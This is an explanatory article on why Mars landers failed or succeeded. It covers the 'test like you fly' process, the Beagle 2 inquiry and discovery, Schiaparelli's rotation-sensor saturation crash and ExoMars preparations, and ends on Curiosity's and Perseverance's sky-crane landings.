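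The team ran more than 50 impact tests, but with the hardware switched off and often with non-working substitutes for the electronics. JPL found that the team never crashed a complete, flight-like probe. It had planned to crash a full, powered probe but cancelled the test midway through the project to save time and use the hardware for a non-destructive test. The team had no suitable air gun to test a probe inside its protective shell. The flight batteries arrived too late for impact tests, so the team relied on tests of eight cells from an earlier batch, in which one cell was physically damaged. Nobody tested the antenna in thin carbon dioxide like Mars's atmosphere, where its sharp tips might have caused an electrical discharge. Once a probe was sealed in its shell, the team could not check whether it still worked.

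The board found that the tests showed the general approach was sound but did not show that the assembled probe would work. It identified four plausible explanations for the loss and had no reason to prefer any of them. According to SpaceRef, investigators concluded that the probes had not been ready to launch.

### From a slogan to a procedure

The board urged JPL to reinforce the principle "test as you fly, and fly as you test", and to assess, compensate for and report any departure from it. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons learned, recommends repeating a test after correcting a flaw in it, or after changing the hardware or software, unless there is a clear reason not to.

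The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that advises the US military on space programmes, developed the principle into a step-by-step process. White and Tilney (2016), in *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide*, note that some spacecraft met all their requirements on the ground and then failed early in their missions. They therefore recommend also testing whether the system can carry out its mission, which is closer to validation than to verification.

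The team first writes out the mission as a timeline and marks every event that has to succeed, paying special attention to events that happen for the first time and to transitions between phases. Then it imagines that the mission has failed and works back to possible causes. White and Tilney trace this step to the engineers of Mars Odyssey, NASA's next Mars mission, who noticed how efficiently the 1999 investigators found flaws that ordinary reviews had missed. The engineers decided to meet before launch as if they were investigating the loss of their own spacecraft. More traditional analyses start from the failure of a single part and trace its effects, which makes it easy to miss cases where every part works but the timing is wrong.

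For each path to failure, the team has to say what evidence would rule it out. A fault tree alone would not have saved Mars Polar Lander, because JPL's specialists had already identified the right failure path before the landing. They also needed a test in which a sensor gave a false signal and then returned to normal.

The tests follow the mission timeline as closely as possible. White and Tilney give the example of STEP Mission 1, a small US research satellite. Its builder repeatedly simulated one 102-minute orbit in a vacuum chamber, resetting the clock to zero each time. The programme's managers then authorised a continuous 12-hour run. About 20 minutes past the second perigee (the lowest point of the orbit), data from the secondary instruments began to overwrite data from the main one. Operators could not have corrected this in orbit, and the shorter runs had ended too early to reveal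 it.

Engineers also record every difference between the test and the flight, called a test exception. Differences that look harmless can hide a fatal fault, as they did on NASA's Wide-Field Infrared Explorer in 1999. When the satellite first switched on the unit that fired its explosive devices, a chip briefly gave random outputs that blew the cover off the telescope. The frozen hydrogen that cooled the telescope escaped as gas, ending the mission. The false command came within 14 milliseconds of power-on, but the test equipment had a 23-millisecond delay to protect its relays, so it recorded nothing. An earlier test had used a power supply whose voltage rose too slowly for the fault to appear.

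No project can investigate every exception equally, so the team concentrates on those that could hide a failure it has imagined. If the team cannot rule out that failure in another way, it adds the exception to the project's risk register, and managers must reduce the risk or knowingly accept it. On Mars Polar Lander, the entry might have read "leg deployment not tested with working sensors", and the obvious way to remove it would have been to deploy the legs again with the sensors working.

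### What end-to-end tests find

White and Tilney report the results of 50 end-to-end tests on 23 spacecraft. In each test, operators ran a spacecraft at the factory from its real ground station, in some cases for weeks. The results include only flaws that would have cut short the primary mission.

| Buyer | Spacecraft | Number of spacecraft | Tests | Serious flaws per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
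| NASA | MESSENGER (Mercury) | 1 | 5 | 6.2 |
| NASA | New Horizons (Pluto) | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| European Space Agency | various | 20 | 40 | 2.6 |
| US Air Force | ARGOS | 1 | 1 | 3 |

White and Tilney give the average as 3.6 flaws per test, though the rows average 3.5. They compare this with four to six for a thermal vacuum test, which finds the most flaws of any environmental test. The figures come from a small and uneven sample, and they do not show whether cheaper tests could have found the same flaws. But the teams ran these tests after they had finished verifying the requirements, so the ordinary checks had already missed the flaws. The length of a test also matters. In one Air Force programme, a demonstration planned to last 72 hours failed in the 68th hour because of software defects that all the earlier testing had missed.

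### When the realistic test is impossible

Some missions cannot be assembled on the ground. In *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, Gill, Gurecki and colleagues describe NASA's plans for its Artemis Moon programme, under which the Orion capsule, commercial landers and other elements would launch separately and meet for the first time in space. For the uncrewed Artemis I mission, NASA tested beforehand with high-fidelity laboratories in several states, but still found many problems only when the real hardware came together at Kennedy Space Center. Later missions would not have that chance to find problems before launch unless NASA deliberately arranged it. It did so for the International Space Station, after first planning to ship and launch the modules with little more than a health check.

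Gill and colleagues propose that every Artemis programme assess its planned tests in the same way, record each exception, score its importance, and document the remaining risk. They also warn against repairing hardware without retesting it. On a 1999 shuttle flight, a metal pin that plugged a damaged tube in an engine came loose and damaged the nozzle. Nobody had fired the engine on the ground after inserting the pin. Of 19 pins that had come out in ground tests, 18 came out in the first firing, so one firing would probably have exposed the problem.

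The main objection to fully realistic tests is that they are often unaffordable or physically impossible. White and Tilney accept this, and have engineers judge whether each proposed test is physically possible, whether the resources exist, whether it would reveal the flaw in question, and whether the result is worth the cost. For example, engineers can fire a rocket stage at full power while it is tied to a stand, but probably not in a chamber that also reproduces the falling air pressure of ascent. If the complete test fails this assessment, the team tests smaller assemblies or shorter parts of the mission and records what those tests leave out.

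This answer is sensible, but the missing test was still necessary. The Deep Space 2 team openly discussed the cancelled impact test at a risk review in June 1998, and senior managers at JPL and NASA agreed to the decision. That is roughly what the process asks for, and both probes were still lost. Recording an exception helps only if someone then finds other evidence or is willing to delay the launch. The cost objection also applies much better to Deep Space 2, whose team lacked the air gun it needed, than to Mars Polar Lander. The lander's team already had the legs, the software and a test procedure, and needed only to run the deployment again and continue through the 40-metre signal.

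## Beagle 2: a lander with too little testing and no signal during descent

Beagle 2 was a small British-led lander that separated from its mothership in December 2003 and was never heard from again. The official inquiry criticised how it was managed and tested. In 2015 scientists announced that they had found it on Mars, apparently in one piece and at least partly unfolded, although many people had assumed that it had crashed.

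Colin Pillinger, a planetary scientist at the Open University, led the project, and the aerospace company EADS-Astrium (now part of Airbus) designed and built the lander to search for chemical signs of past or present life. It travelled on the European Space Agency's orbiter Mars Express, which released it on 19 December, six days before it landed on Christmas Day.

### A pocket watch with the antenna inside

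*Identification of the Beagle 2 lander on Mars* (Bridges, Clemmet and colleagues, 2017) describes Beagle 2's planned landing. The probe would enter the atmosphere at 5.6 kilometres per second behind a heat shield. A pilot parachute would slow it below the speed of sound, and it would then shed the heat shield and back cover and open its main parachute 2.6 kilometres up. A radar would trigger the airbags at about 280 metres. The lander would drop the parachute when it first hit the ground, then bounce for up to 500 metres. Once it stopped, the airbags would separate and spring away, and the lander would fall the last metre.

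The lander resembled a pocket watch, with a bowl 66 centimetres across and a hinged lid. Four solar panels were stacked in the lid, and the software would open them one at a time. If a panel stuck, the software would move on to the next after a while. This protected the power supply, since the other three panels could still provide power, but not the radio, because the antenna was inside the lid and remained covered until all four panels had opened.

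Until then the lander also depended on its battery, which gave it little time to recover from a fault. *Mars Surface Platform Capabilities Study (MSPC) Executive Summary* (2021), an Airbus study for ESA of a possible successor, calls these two features "fundamental design flaws". The first made every panel a single-point failure, meaning an item with no backup whose failure ends or cripples the mission. For illustration, if each panel had a 98 percent chance of opening, independently of the others, the chance that all four opened would be 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent.

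### What the team tested and what it cancelled

The airbags came from the American company that had made them for NASA's Pathfinder lander, but Beagle 2 was much smaller and needed a different design. According to the team's list of lessons, excerpted in SpaceDaily's *Beagle 2* (2004), early tests of the airbags failed. The team kept the design but changed how the airbags would be used. It delayed inflation so that the ammonia inside had less time to leak or react with the fabric. It also reduced the landing speed, which allowed a lower pressure and made bursting less likely. The team admitted that its original plan would probably have ended the mission. An extra protective layer would have made the airbags tougher, but the mass and volume limits left no room for it.

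The team ran ten airbag tests and judged the last four, which used the revised conditions, successful. These successes are encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that fails one landing in five would pass four tests in a row 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). More tests would have helped, but Europe had no suitable facility and the American ones were expensive.

The team tested the main parachute at low altitude, using coated fabric to imitate the effect of thin air, because a realistic test cost too much. For the pilot parachute, it relied on the design's "heritage" from Huygens, ESA's probe to Saturn's moon Titan. That heritage consisted only of ground tests and high-altitude tests of parts of the parachute system, because Huygens did not land until January 2005, more than a year after Beagle 2.

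The two most important cancelled tests were a drop test of the lander and a test firing of the devices that ejected the pilot parachute and released the protective shell, to see how the probe withstood the shock. Technicians shock-tested components and checked that they worked before and afterwards, but they didn't do this under operational conditions, so they could have missed a momentary fault such as a processor reset.

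American export rules also kept some of the team, including the engineers responsible for the whole probe, from seeing the full designs of the airbags, the gas system and the pilot parachute, which were among the probe's riskiest parts.

### A spacecraft managed as an instrument

ESA normally builds a science spacecraft itself, while member states pay for the instruments and supervise the scientists who make them. ESA treated Beagle 2 as one of these instruments. If a camera fails, the other instruments can still work, and ESA's engineers control everything the camera depends on. But Beagle 2 had its own heat shield, parachutes, power supply and radio, and it had to use them without help from the orbiter.

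The joint ESA and UK Commission of Inquiry called this status a fundamental error that led to "many subsequent problems", according to *Beagle 2 mission should never have got off the ground, concludes inquiry* (Times Higher Education, 2005). ESA's peer reviewers had approved the lander on condition that it was fully funded from the start. It was not, so the Commission held that ESA should not have confirmed the selection. Without guaranteed money, the project was slow to assemble its engineering team, and the launch date could not move because Mars would be unusually close in 2003. Pillinger later disputed that the project had too little money overall. His 2006 submission to Parliament, *Bridging the Gap in the Exploration of Mars*, argued that the money came too late to reduce the risks, so he seems to agree with the Commission at least on the timing.

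The mass limit caused similar uncertainty. The probe's original limit on Mars Express was 60 kilograms, and nearly all the later growth was in the landing system, mainly the airbags. In August 2002 the team formally asked for 69 kilograms, but got no decision until it delivered the finished probe in March 2003, at 68.9 kilograms. For those seven months the designers did not know whether ESA would agree to launch what they were building, so it was hopeless to ask for more mass to add margin.

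In 2000, ESA asked JPL for an independent review of Beagle 2. According to The Space Review's *A different kind of openness*, the reviewers thought the lander could work but was very risky, had no redundancy, and needed better management. ESA never set up a programme to carry out their recommendations. John Casani, who had led the Mars Polar Lander inquiry, also led this review and later sat on the Beagle 2 Commission. The Commission's complaint that ESA had neglected the review therefore came partly from the person who had led it, although nobody seems to have disputed the complaint.

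### An inquiry without data

The Commission, led by ESA's inspector general René Bonnefoy, began work in February 2004 and finished in about ten weeks. It found a few credible causes but could not establish any of them, because Beagle 2 had sent nothing since leaving Mars Express. The lander had no equipment for transmitting during descent. Bridges and colleagues explain that nothing would have been in position to receive a signal. Mars Express was entering orbit at the time, Mars Odyssey was committed to preparations for NASA's two rovers, and Mars was out of view of the British radio telescope assisting the mission.

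That explains why the project left out a transmitter, but earlier planning had determined where the orbiters would be. By then the loss of Mars Polar Lander had also shown that engineers may be unable to determine why a lander failed if it sends no signal during descent. ESA's head of operations, Paolo Ferri, said in BBC News' *Beagle2*, "You're allowed to fail so long as you know why you failed."

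ESA and the British government accepted all 19 of the Commission's recommendations, which Times Higher Education's *Lessons learnt from Beagle 2 and plans to implement recommendations* (2004) gives in full. The first few, on management, call for an experienced agency to run any future lander and its orbiter as one project, for sponsors to commit the full cost at the start, and for a formal process to follow up independent reviews.

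The recommendations include "robust margins" (Recommendation 10), a minimum of telemetry (measurements sent by radio) during entry and descent (11), shock tests on the complete system (13), and "adequate and realistic deployment tests" (14). Others concern particular weaknesses. The probe had no backup for detecting that it had entered the atmosphere, the event from which the rest of the landing was timed. The team had also removed internal connectors to save mass, which made the final wiring harder to check.

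Two more recommendations concern collisions between parts that separate during the descent. Recommendation 17 asks for the back cover and heat shield to come away in a stable, predictable way, so that the shield cannot hit the lander. Recommendation 18 relies on a quantity called the ballistic coefficient:

ballistic coefficient = mass ÷ (drag coefficient × frontal area)

An object with a higher ballistic coefficient falls faster. Two separated objects with nearly equal coefficients fall at nearly the same speed and can stay close enough to collide. The Commission wanted future designers to make the coefficients clearly different or prevent contact in some other way.

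ESA and the government at first published only these recommendations, citing commercial confidentiality. They released the full findings in February 2005, after *New Scientist* filed a freedom of information request. ESA's next Mars lander, Schiaparelli, did transmit data during its descent in 2016, and investigators used the data to work out why it crashed.

### Found on the surface

In 2004 analysts used the known path of Mars Express to recalculate where Beagle 2 should have come down. This shrank the search area from about 14,500 square kilometres to about 340. From 2006, NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter could photograph the area at 25 to 30 centimetres per pixel. Michael Croon, a former member of the Mars Express operations team, noticed a gap in the coverage and requested a picture of it. In November 2014 he spotted a possible lander in that picture, about four kilometres from the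 centre of the recalculated area.

Further pictures showed the same bright object under different lighting, and a systematic search of the surroundings found nothing else like it. When ESA announced the discovery in *Beagle-2 lander found on Mars*, it thought that one to three of the four panels had opened. Bridges and colleagues later combined several pictures to bring out finer detail and concluded that the lid and three panels could have opened, and possibly all four.

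The pictures may never show how many panels opened. A panel is 57 centimetres wide, so it covers only about two pixels in an ordinary picture, and sunlight glinting off the lander changes its apparent shape from one picture to the next. Even one closed panel would have covered the antenna, which would explain the silence. If all four opened, something else must have failed, such as the antenna or its wiring. In 2021 Airbus still described the loss as unexplained.

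### The suspicions after the discovery

The intact lander weakened Pillinger's own theory most. He had blamed unusually thin air and, according to FlightGlobal's *Report cites lack of funding, poor management of project*, dismissed the suspected heat-shield collision as a "red herring". But if thin air had left the probe travelling too fast for its parachute, it would probably have smashed on the ground. The Commission had already judged that atmospheric conditions were not a probable cause.

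Pillinger was probably right about the heat shield, however. The lander is lying flat and partly open, which would be hard to explain after a serious collision, though a lighter one remains possible. An object 12 metres from the lander may be the heat shield, but its closeness is not evidence of a collision, because the models had predicted that the shield would land within 100 to 200 metres. The discovery also makes it very unlikely that the probe failed to detect the atmosphere, burned up, or lost its main parachute.

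The airbags' performance is harder to judge. They evidently prevented a destructive crash, but Mark Sims, the mission manager, told BBC News that a punctured airbag might have failed to separate properly and blocked the panels. He also suggested that a heavy bounce might have bent the structure and obstructed the panels, which had little clearance. Sims called both ideas "pure speculation". In either case, a fault during landing would have caused the deployment fault a few minutes later.

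That makes the recommendations on shock and deployment tests seem more justified than they did in 2004. According to CORDIS's *Report examines possible reasons for Beagle 2 disappearance*, the team insisted in its own inquiry that it had tested every stage of the deployment many times. But it had cancelled the drop test, so it apparently never opened a complete lander right after a realistic landing. Mars Polar Lander's engineers had made a similar mistake with its legs and software.

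Descent telemetry would have shown in 2003 that the parachutes and airbags had worked, so the investigators could have ruled out most of the possible causes on their list. It probably would not have explained why the lander sent no signal from the ground. Finding that out would have required an antenna that worked before anything unfolded, which the 19 recommendations don't explicitly include. The Airbus redesign puts the antenna on the outside, where the lander can use it immediately.

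### Judging the tests by the outcome

Bridges and colleagues wrote that the discovery showed the engineering to be "basically sound", and Airbus said it "largely vindicated" the design and the approach to landing. Both groups had reason to be generous, since Sims and the lander's chief engineer, Jim Clemmet, had co-written the paper and Airbus had built the lander. They have a point about the landing system, which did something difficult with very little mass. But one landing is little evidence that the system was reliable, because a system that works 95 percent of the time is less than twice as likely to succeed on a single attempt as one that works half the time.

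Pillinger recalled the chairman of a parliamentary committee telling him that "you should have been 95% certain it was going to work". Nobody could have reached that figure on such a budget by counting successful tests. A system that was only 95 percent reliable would still pass 45 tests in a row about one time in ten (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10), and Beagle 2's airbags had ten tests, some of which failed. The team would have needed large margins and well-checked models to justify such confidence, but the limits on mass and time left it with little of either.

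A well-tested lander can also hit a rock, so the silence doesn't prove that the tests were inadequate. Sims thought the cause was probably "sheer bad luck". The stronger criticism is that people could have recognized before launch that the risks were poor ones to accept, whether or not all four panels opened on Christmas Day. The team had planned the drop test and the shock tests, but cancelled them because of problems with development, schedule and funding. ESA had the 2000 review, and the drawings showed that one stuck panel would leave the lander unable to communicate.

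## Schiaparelli: a simulation that left out the parachute's real motion

ESA's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its software calculated that the lander was already below the ground. The lander had swung under its newly opened parachute faster than its rotation sensor could measure, so the software miscalculated which way the lander was pointing. The software then released the parachute early and stopped the braking engines about 3.7 kilometres above the surface.

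Schiaparelli's main purpose was to practise landing before ESA and its Russian partner, Roscosmos, sent a rover. Thales Alenia Space in Italy led the companies that built Schiaparelli. Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues explain in *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* (2022) that the project applied the lessons of Beagle 2 and checked its progress on them at each ESA review. An inquiry board under ESA's inspector general, Toni Tolker-Nielsen, could follow the failure almost step by step using the data that Schiaparelli transmitted during its descent.

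### From a swing to a negative height

Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, gives the sequence of events. The heat shield slowed the lander as planned, and the parachute opened just above Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound), within the range that engineers had predicted. The lander then began to swing about 2.5 times a second. For a regular swing,

peak rotation rate = 2π × swings per second × largest angle

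At 2.5 swings per second, a tilt of only 12 degrees to either side produces a peak rotation rate of about 188 degrees per second. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) gives the rotation sensor's limit as 187.5 degrees per second.

The sensor was part of the inertial measurement unit, a box that measures rotation and acceleration. The software tracked the lander's orientation by adding up the rotation rates over time. When the rate passed the limit, the unit turned on a warning called a saturation flag, and while the flag was on, the software used the limit as the rotation rate. The flag stayed on for about a second while the lander was swinging back and forth. Much of the lander's rotation cancelled out, but the software added up a steady turn in one direction. A steady turn at 187.5 degrees per second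 reaches 165 degrees, the error the board found, in 0.88 seconds.

The error did no harm for more than a minute. The swinging died down, the front heat shield fell away, and the radar switched on and gave sensible readings. The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam, called the slant range, and the software converted it into height:

height = slant range × cos(angle between the beam and the vertical)

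For a lander hanging almost upright, the cosine is close to 1. But the software's estimate of the angle was off by about 165 degrees, so a slant range of 3.7 kilometres gave an altitude of 3.7 × (−0.966), or about −3.6 kilometres.

The software compared the radar with its own navigation, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. Engineers had decided that the software should use the radar anyway in that case, because the craft could not land without radar. The calculated height was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the software released it and started the engines two seconds later.

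The rule for stopping the engines used the lander's energy, combining height and speed. Aboudan and colleagues' radar figures give a descent speed of about 79 metres per second, and Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared. By the software's reckoning, the energy per kilogram was therefore roughly

3.7 × (−3,600) + 79² ÷ 2 ≈ −10,200 joules

A lander on the ground would have zero energy. The software stopped the engines as soon as it could, after three seconds instead of the 30 given in ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell for another 34 seconds, switching on its surface systems as if it had landed, and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

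Engineers soon reproduced this sequence in computer simulations, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), so there is little doubt about it. The cause of the violent swinging is less certain. The board concluded that rapid changes in the parachute's open area could explain the swinging by themselves, but it also listed gusts and uneven inflation among the main contributors.

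### What the simulator and the test bench left out

The project relied on one end-to-end simulator to verify the descent. The simulator combined models of the atmosphere, the lander's aerodynamics, the radar, the engines and the parachute, among others. Tolker-Nielsen warns that a mistake in any one of these models "can ruin everything".

The parachute model had two important simplifications. It assumed that the position in which the parachute began to inflate depended on the lander's orientation, although NASA's experience showed no such relationship. It also left out area oscillations, in which a parachute at supersonic speed repeatedly narrows and widens, making its pull surge. As a result, the simulated lander swung much less than the real one. When JPL ran its own, more detailed model after the crash, the lander's motion exceeded the sensor's limit in many of the simulated landings.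 The board compared the flight with earlier NASA wind-tunnel tests and landings and concluded that the team should have expected such motion.

The project tested the full-size parachute in a wind tunnel at NASA's Ames Research Center. Ball and colleagues describe this as a test of the loads and the deployment sequence. The test could not show how the parachute would behave at Mach 2, because the air in that tunnel moves slower than sound.

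The project also had a test bench that ran the flight software on flight-like electronics. Its parachute model had the same gap. The bench included a real inertial measurement unit, but engineers used it only to check the electrical connections and polarity. They could not feed motion into it, so the software never received rotation rates from the real sensor during a simulated descent. The simulations used a mathematical model of the unit by Thales Alenia Space. The board thought the unit's supplier should have written such an intricate model, or at least validated it.

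The team believed that the saturation flag would last 15 milliseconds. Nobody measured its duration when accepting the unit or tested the unit in saturation after delivery. Holding the rate at 187.5 degrees per second for 15 milliseconds adds an error of less than 3 degrees, which would have been harmless, but the flag actually lasted more than sixty times as long. Spinning the unit past its limit on a turntable was probably the easiest chance to prevent the crash, because it would have shown how long the flag lasted. Investigators later tested the unit beyond its limit, and it worked normally.

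The software also met its specification. It even reproduced an error in the sign of the saturated rotation rate, which came from an incomplete requirement, though tests after the crash showed that this error made no difference. Checking the software against its requirements could not have revealed that the models of the sensor and the parachute were wrong.

### Random runs and worst cases

Engineers used the simulator for Monte Carlo simulation, running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their assumed ranges. The results show how widely the outcome varies and how much margin the design needs. They can also reveal bad combinations of inputs that nobody would have thought to try. NASA uses this method for its own landers.

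Simulation results can also look more certain than they are. If 10,000 runs produce no failures, the statistical rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the simulated lander's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The real lander's rate could be higher if the model leaves out oscillations in the parachute's area, and more runs would not reveal them.

Random draws also seldom combine several bad inputs. Suppose five independent inputs each have a 5 percent chance of being near their worst value. All five will be bad together in about three runs out of ten million (0.05⁵), so 10,000 runs would almost certainly miss that combination. Missing it matters little if the inputs are independent, but if one gust can make several of them worse at once, the true risk is much higher than the simulation's estimate.

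In a worst-case analysis, engineers instead find the most influential inputs, set them all to their worst credible values, and calculate the result. Schiaparelli's team had good reason to do this, because its Monte Carlo runs had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second and the sensor's limit was only 25 percent higher. The board found that nobody had explored what a worse combination of inputs would do. The team also did not study the consequences of saturation, because it did not expect saturation to occur.

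A worst-case analysis with the same parachute model would still have left out the parachute's area oscillations. It might have exposed the danger if engineers had chosen a pessimistic angle between the parachute's line and the lander, since the board thought that an angle of more than 8 or 9 degrees was enough to saturate the sensor. For the rover mission, the board suggested that engineers also simulate a simple oscillating pull on the lander and vary its strength and direction. They could then find out how much shaking the guidance system tolerates without having to predict exactly what the parachute will do. This seems to be the board's best idea on modelling, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing which effect the detailed model has left out.

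The usual objection to worst-case design is that it makes spacecraft heavy, and Schiaparelli's heat shield is a good example. *Exploitation of ESA Flight Data* (Johnstone, Stindt and colleagues, 2019), a study for ESA, reports that near the edge of the front shield, the heating used for the design was up to 6.5 times the best estimate of the real heating, because several cautious assumptions had multiplied together. According to the study, the front and back shields could each have been 30 percent lighter and still had a conservative margin. A lander designed this way throughout might be too heavy to fly. The board therefore wanted engineers to vary each input separately first, to show where extra margin was worth its mass.

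Johnstone and colleagues also propose multiplying the peak rotation rates from Monte Carlo simulations by a safety factor. Their evidence includes SuperMax, a capsule that tested a parachute on Earth and, like Schiaparelli, rotated faster than predicted just after the parachute inflated. A model updated after Schiaparelli's flight reproduced SuperMax's peak rate, but the simulated swings died away too slowly. A safety factor is easy to apply, but two flights are little evidence for how large it should be.

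### A warning with the wrong response

Schiaparelli's software could have detected its error. A lander that is still descending cannot be kilometres underground, and its height cannot drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been nearly upside down.

Tolker-Nielsen's board recommended adding such plausibility checks to the software. These would compare the calculated orientation, height and acceleration with what is physically possible and with the timeline predicted before the flight. A check alone would not have been enough, because the existing comparison had already detected the conflict between the radar and the navigation. The engineers had considered only that the radar might be wrong, so the software kept the false orientation and combined it with a correct radar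 reading.

The board believed that a better response to the saturation might still have saved the landing. The radar had four beams pointing in different directions, so the lander's tilt relative to the ground could be calculated from their ranges. After the crash, Aboudan and colleagues fitted a flat surface to the four distances in two sets of readings, taken about 20 and 10 seconds before the lander dropped its parachute. They found heights of 5,544 and 4,756 metres, with tilts of 20 and 5 degrees. The lander therefore had good information about its height and tilt before the fatal decision.

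This is harder to do during a descent than at a desk. The radar cannot measure which way the lander is facing around the vertical axis, and the calculation works best over flat ground, which Schiaparelli happened to have. A backup mode also needs its own software, which engineers have to test, and a false alarm could ruin a good landing. But these are reasons to design the checks carefully, and the board did not accept the lack of backup hardware as an excuse for omitting them. The project had given up redundant electronics partway through development because it was short of money. The board found that pressure to meet the 2016 launch date had then encouraged shortcuts in how the software handled faults.

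### Two remarks about tests and success

The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute, but the board concluded that the test would not have revealed the problem because it would have been subsonic. In NASA's experience, the irregular forces on a parachute grow rapidly above Mach 1.4 and become severe at Mach 2. A successful drop could even have increased the team's confidence in a parachute model that was wrong at the speed at which the parachute would open on Mars. The relevant test would have opened the parachute at supersonic speed in thin air, as NASA later did for its Perseverance rover, using rockets.

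If the saturation flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, as the team believed it would, the landing would probably have succeeded. The board also wrote that, in that case, "the other root causes would probably never have been identified". Jan Woerner, then ESA's director general, made much the same point when the agency published the findings.

They may have been slightly too pessimistic. Schiaparelli stored far more data than it could transmit during the descent, and would have sent the rest after a safe landing. A science team was waiting to analyse the descent and would quite likely have noticed that the lander had rotated faster than predicted. The study that found the excessive margins on the heat shield shows that engineers do sometimes learn from parts that worked. But they would have had much less reason to examine how the software responded to an impossible height, because that part of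 the software would never have caused trouble.

A successful landing would also have made the flawed design seem reliable. As of 2017, the rover's lander was due to use the same radar, a parachute model developed from Schiaparelli's, and a guidance design that the board described as "strongly inherited" from it. Engineers could have cited Schiaparelli's flight as evidence for all three. The rover's lander might then have met a stronger swing or a different sensor fault, with a much more valuable payload on board.

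### The Rosalind Franklin lander

The rover, Rosalind Franklin, will drill below the Martian surface to look for evidence of life. Half of the board's 16 recommendations concern its mission. In these, the board asks engineers to make the guidance system tolerate saturation, for example by ignoring the rotation sensor while a parachute opens, and to make full use of two inertial measurement units. It also asks that JPL check the European parachute model with its own tools. Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks on ExoMars* reported that the new lander would have a differently designed measurement unit.

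The new lander uses two main parachutes, each pulled out by a smaller pilot parachute. The first, 15 metres wide, slows the lander from supersonic speed. The second, which is lighter and 35 metres wide, opens below the speed of sound. Earlier versions failed in tests in 2019 and 2020, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Recertifies ExoMars Parachutes After Years in Storage*. ESA's *First high-altitude drop test success for ExoMars parachute* reports that in 2021 the first parachute performed well in a drop from a balloon, and the second slowed the test vehicle as expected despite minor damage. Later drops left only tears of one or two centimetres, which ESA's *Double drop test success for ExoMars parachutes* calls insignificant.

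Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 halted the mission, and the parachutes went into storage. On 7 July 2025, engineers dropped them again from 29 kilometres above northern Sweden to check that they still worked. The engineer Luca Ferracina says in ESA's *ExoMars parachutes ready for martian deployment* that the test's combination of speed and air density was "exactly the same" as on Mars. That may be true of the second parachute, but it is doubtful for the first, which has to open at supersonic speed on Mars. The test vehicle reached almost the speed of sound in about 20 seconds of free fall.

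This difference matters because the load on a parachute depends mainly on dynamic pressure, which is half the air density multiplied by the square of the speed, while area oscillations depend on the Mach number. A slower fall through denser air can therefore produce the right load. The drop tests are good evidence that the parachutes come out of their bags properly and are strong enough, but by the Schiaparelli board's reasoning, they are little evidence of how the lander will swing at Mach 2. For that, the mission still depends on better models and on guidance that works even if the models are wrong.

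The board also wanted the rover project to make up for the part of the landing that Schiaparelli never demonstrated, the powered descent after the parachute comes off. That task has since changed because the original landing platform, which Russia was to build, is being replaced. In 2025 ESA chose Airbus to build the new one, with NASA providing engines, heaters for the rover and the launch, according to Ferra.ru's *Airbus создаст посадочную площадку для марсохода* (2025). NASA delivered the first braking engines in 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *США поставили Европе тормозные двигатели для миссии ExoMars* (2026). The platform also has four new legs, which must unfold in under a second, less than a kilometre above the ground. ESA's *Martian legs inspection* reports that engineers were checking the legs in late 2026, before sending them to Stevenage, England, in 2027 to join the spacecraft.

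Engineers have also begun to rehearse what happens after the landing. ESA's *ExoMars rover twin rehearses first drive* (2026) describes how they drove a full-size model of the rover off a landing platform more than 20 times over two months, in simulated Martian gravity. The platform has ramps at both ends in case rocks block one. In December 2026 the heat shields were in Bordeaux, and according to ESA's *Mars reentry*, final integration with the rest of the spacecraft is due in Turin in early 2027. The launch is due in 2028 and the landing in 2030.

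## Curiosity and Perseverance: a landing system never run whole before Mars

NASA landed the Curiosity rover in August 2012 and the Perseverance rover in February 2021 by lowering each on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered frame. Nobody had run this landing system from start to finish before Curiosity used it on Mars. Engineers had tested the parts separately and combined the results in a computer simulation. Both landings succeeded, and the data recorded during descent show which predictions were accurate and which were wrong but did no harm.

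### From the heat shield to the cables

Curiosity entered the atmosphere at 5.8 kilometres per second and reached the ground seven minutes later. According to Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*, the spacecraft changed configuration eight times and used 59 explosive charges during the landing, all without help from Earth.

The heat shield does most of the braking. The capsule's centre of mass is off to one side, so it flies at an angle and generates some lift. The software steers by rolling the capsule. Just before the parachute phase, the capsule ejects six weights to straighten its flight. A mortar then fires the parachute at about 1.7 times the speed of sound. Some 20 seconds later, the heat shield drops away and the radar can start measuring height and speed.

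After almost two minutes on the parachute, the descent stage (the frame with the engines) falls out of the back cover with the rover attached beneath it. It falls freely for a second, then starts its engines and moves sideways to avoid the parachute. NASA calls the last phase the sky crane. About 20 metres above the ground, the descent stage begins to lower the rover on three cables, and both continue down at 0.75 metres per second until the wheels touch the ground. The descent stage then cuts the cables and flies off to crash at a safe distance.

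### Why Earth has no suitable test site

The Perseverance figures in Karlgaard, Schoenenberger and colleagues, in *Mars Entry, Descent, and Landing Instrumentation 2 Trajectory, Aerodynamics, and Atmosphere Reconstruction*, show what a rehearsal would have to reproduce. The parachute opened at 414 metres per second, with a dynamic pressure of 518 pascals. That gives the density of the air:

density = 2 × dynamic pressure ÷ speed² = 2 × 518 ÷ 414² ≈ 0.006 kilograms per cubic metre

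On Earth, the air is that thin about 37 kilometres up. When Perseverance separated from its back cover, the air density was about 0.014 kg/m³, the same as about 32 kilometres above Earth. A full rehearsal would therefore need solid ground at an altitude that only balloons and rockets reach.

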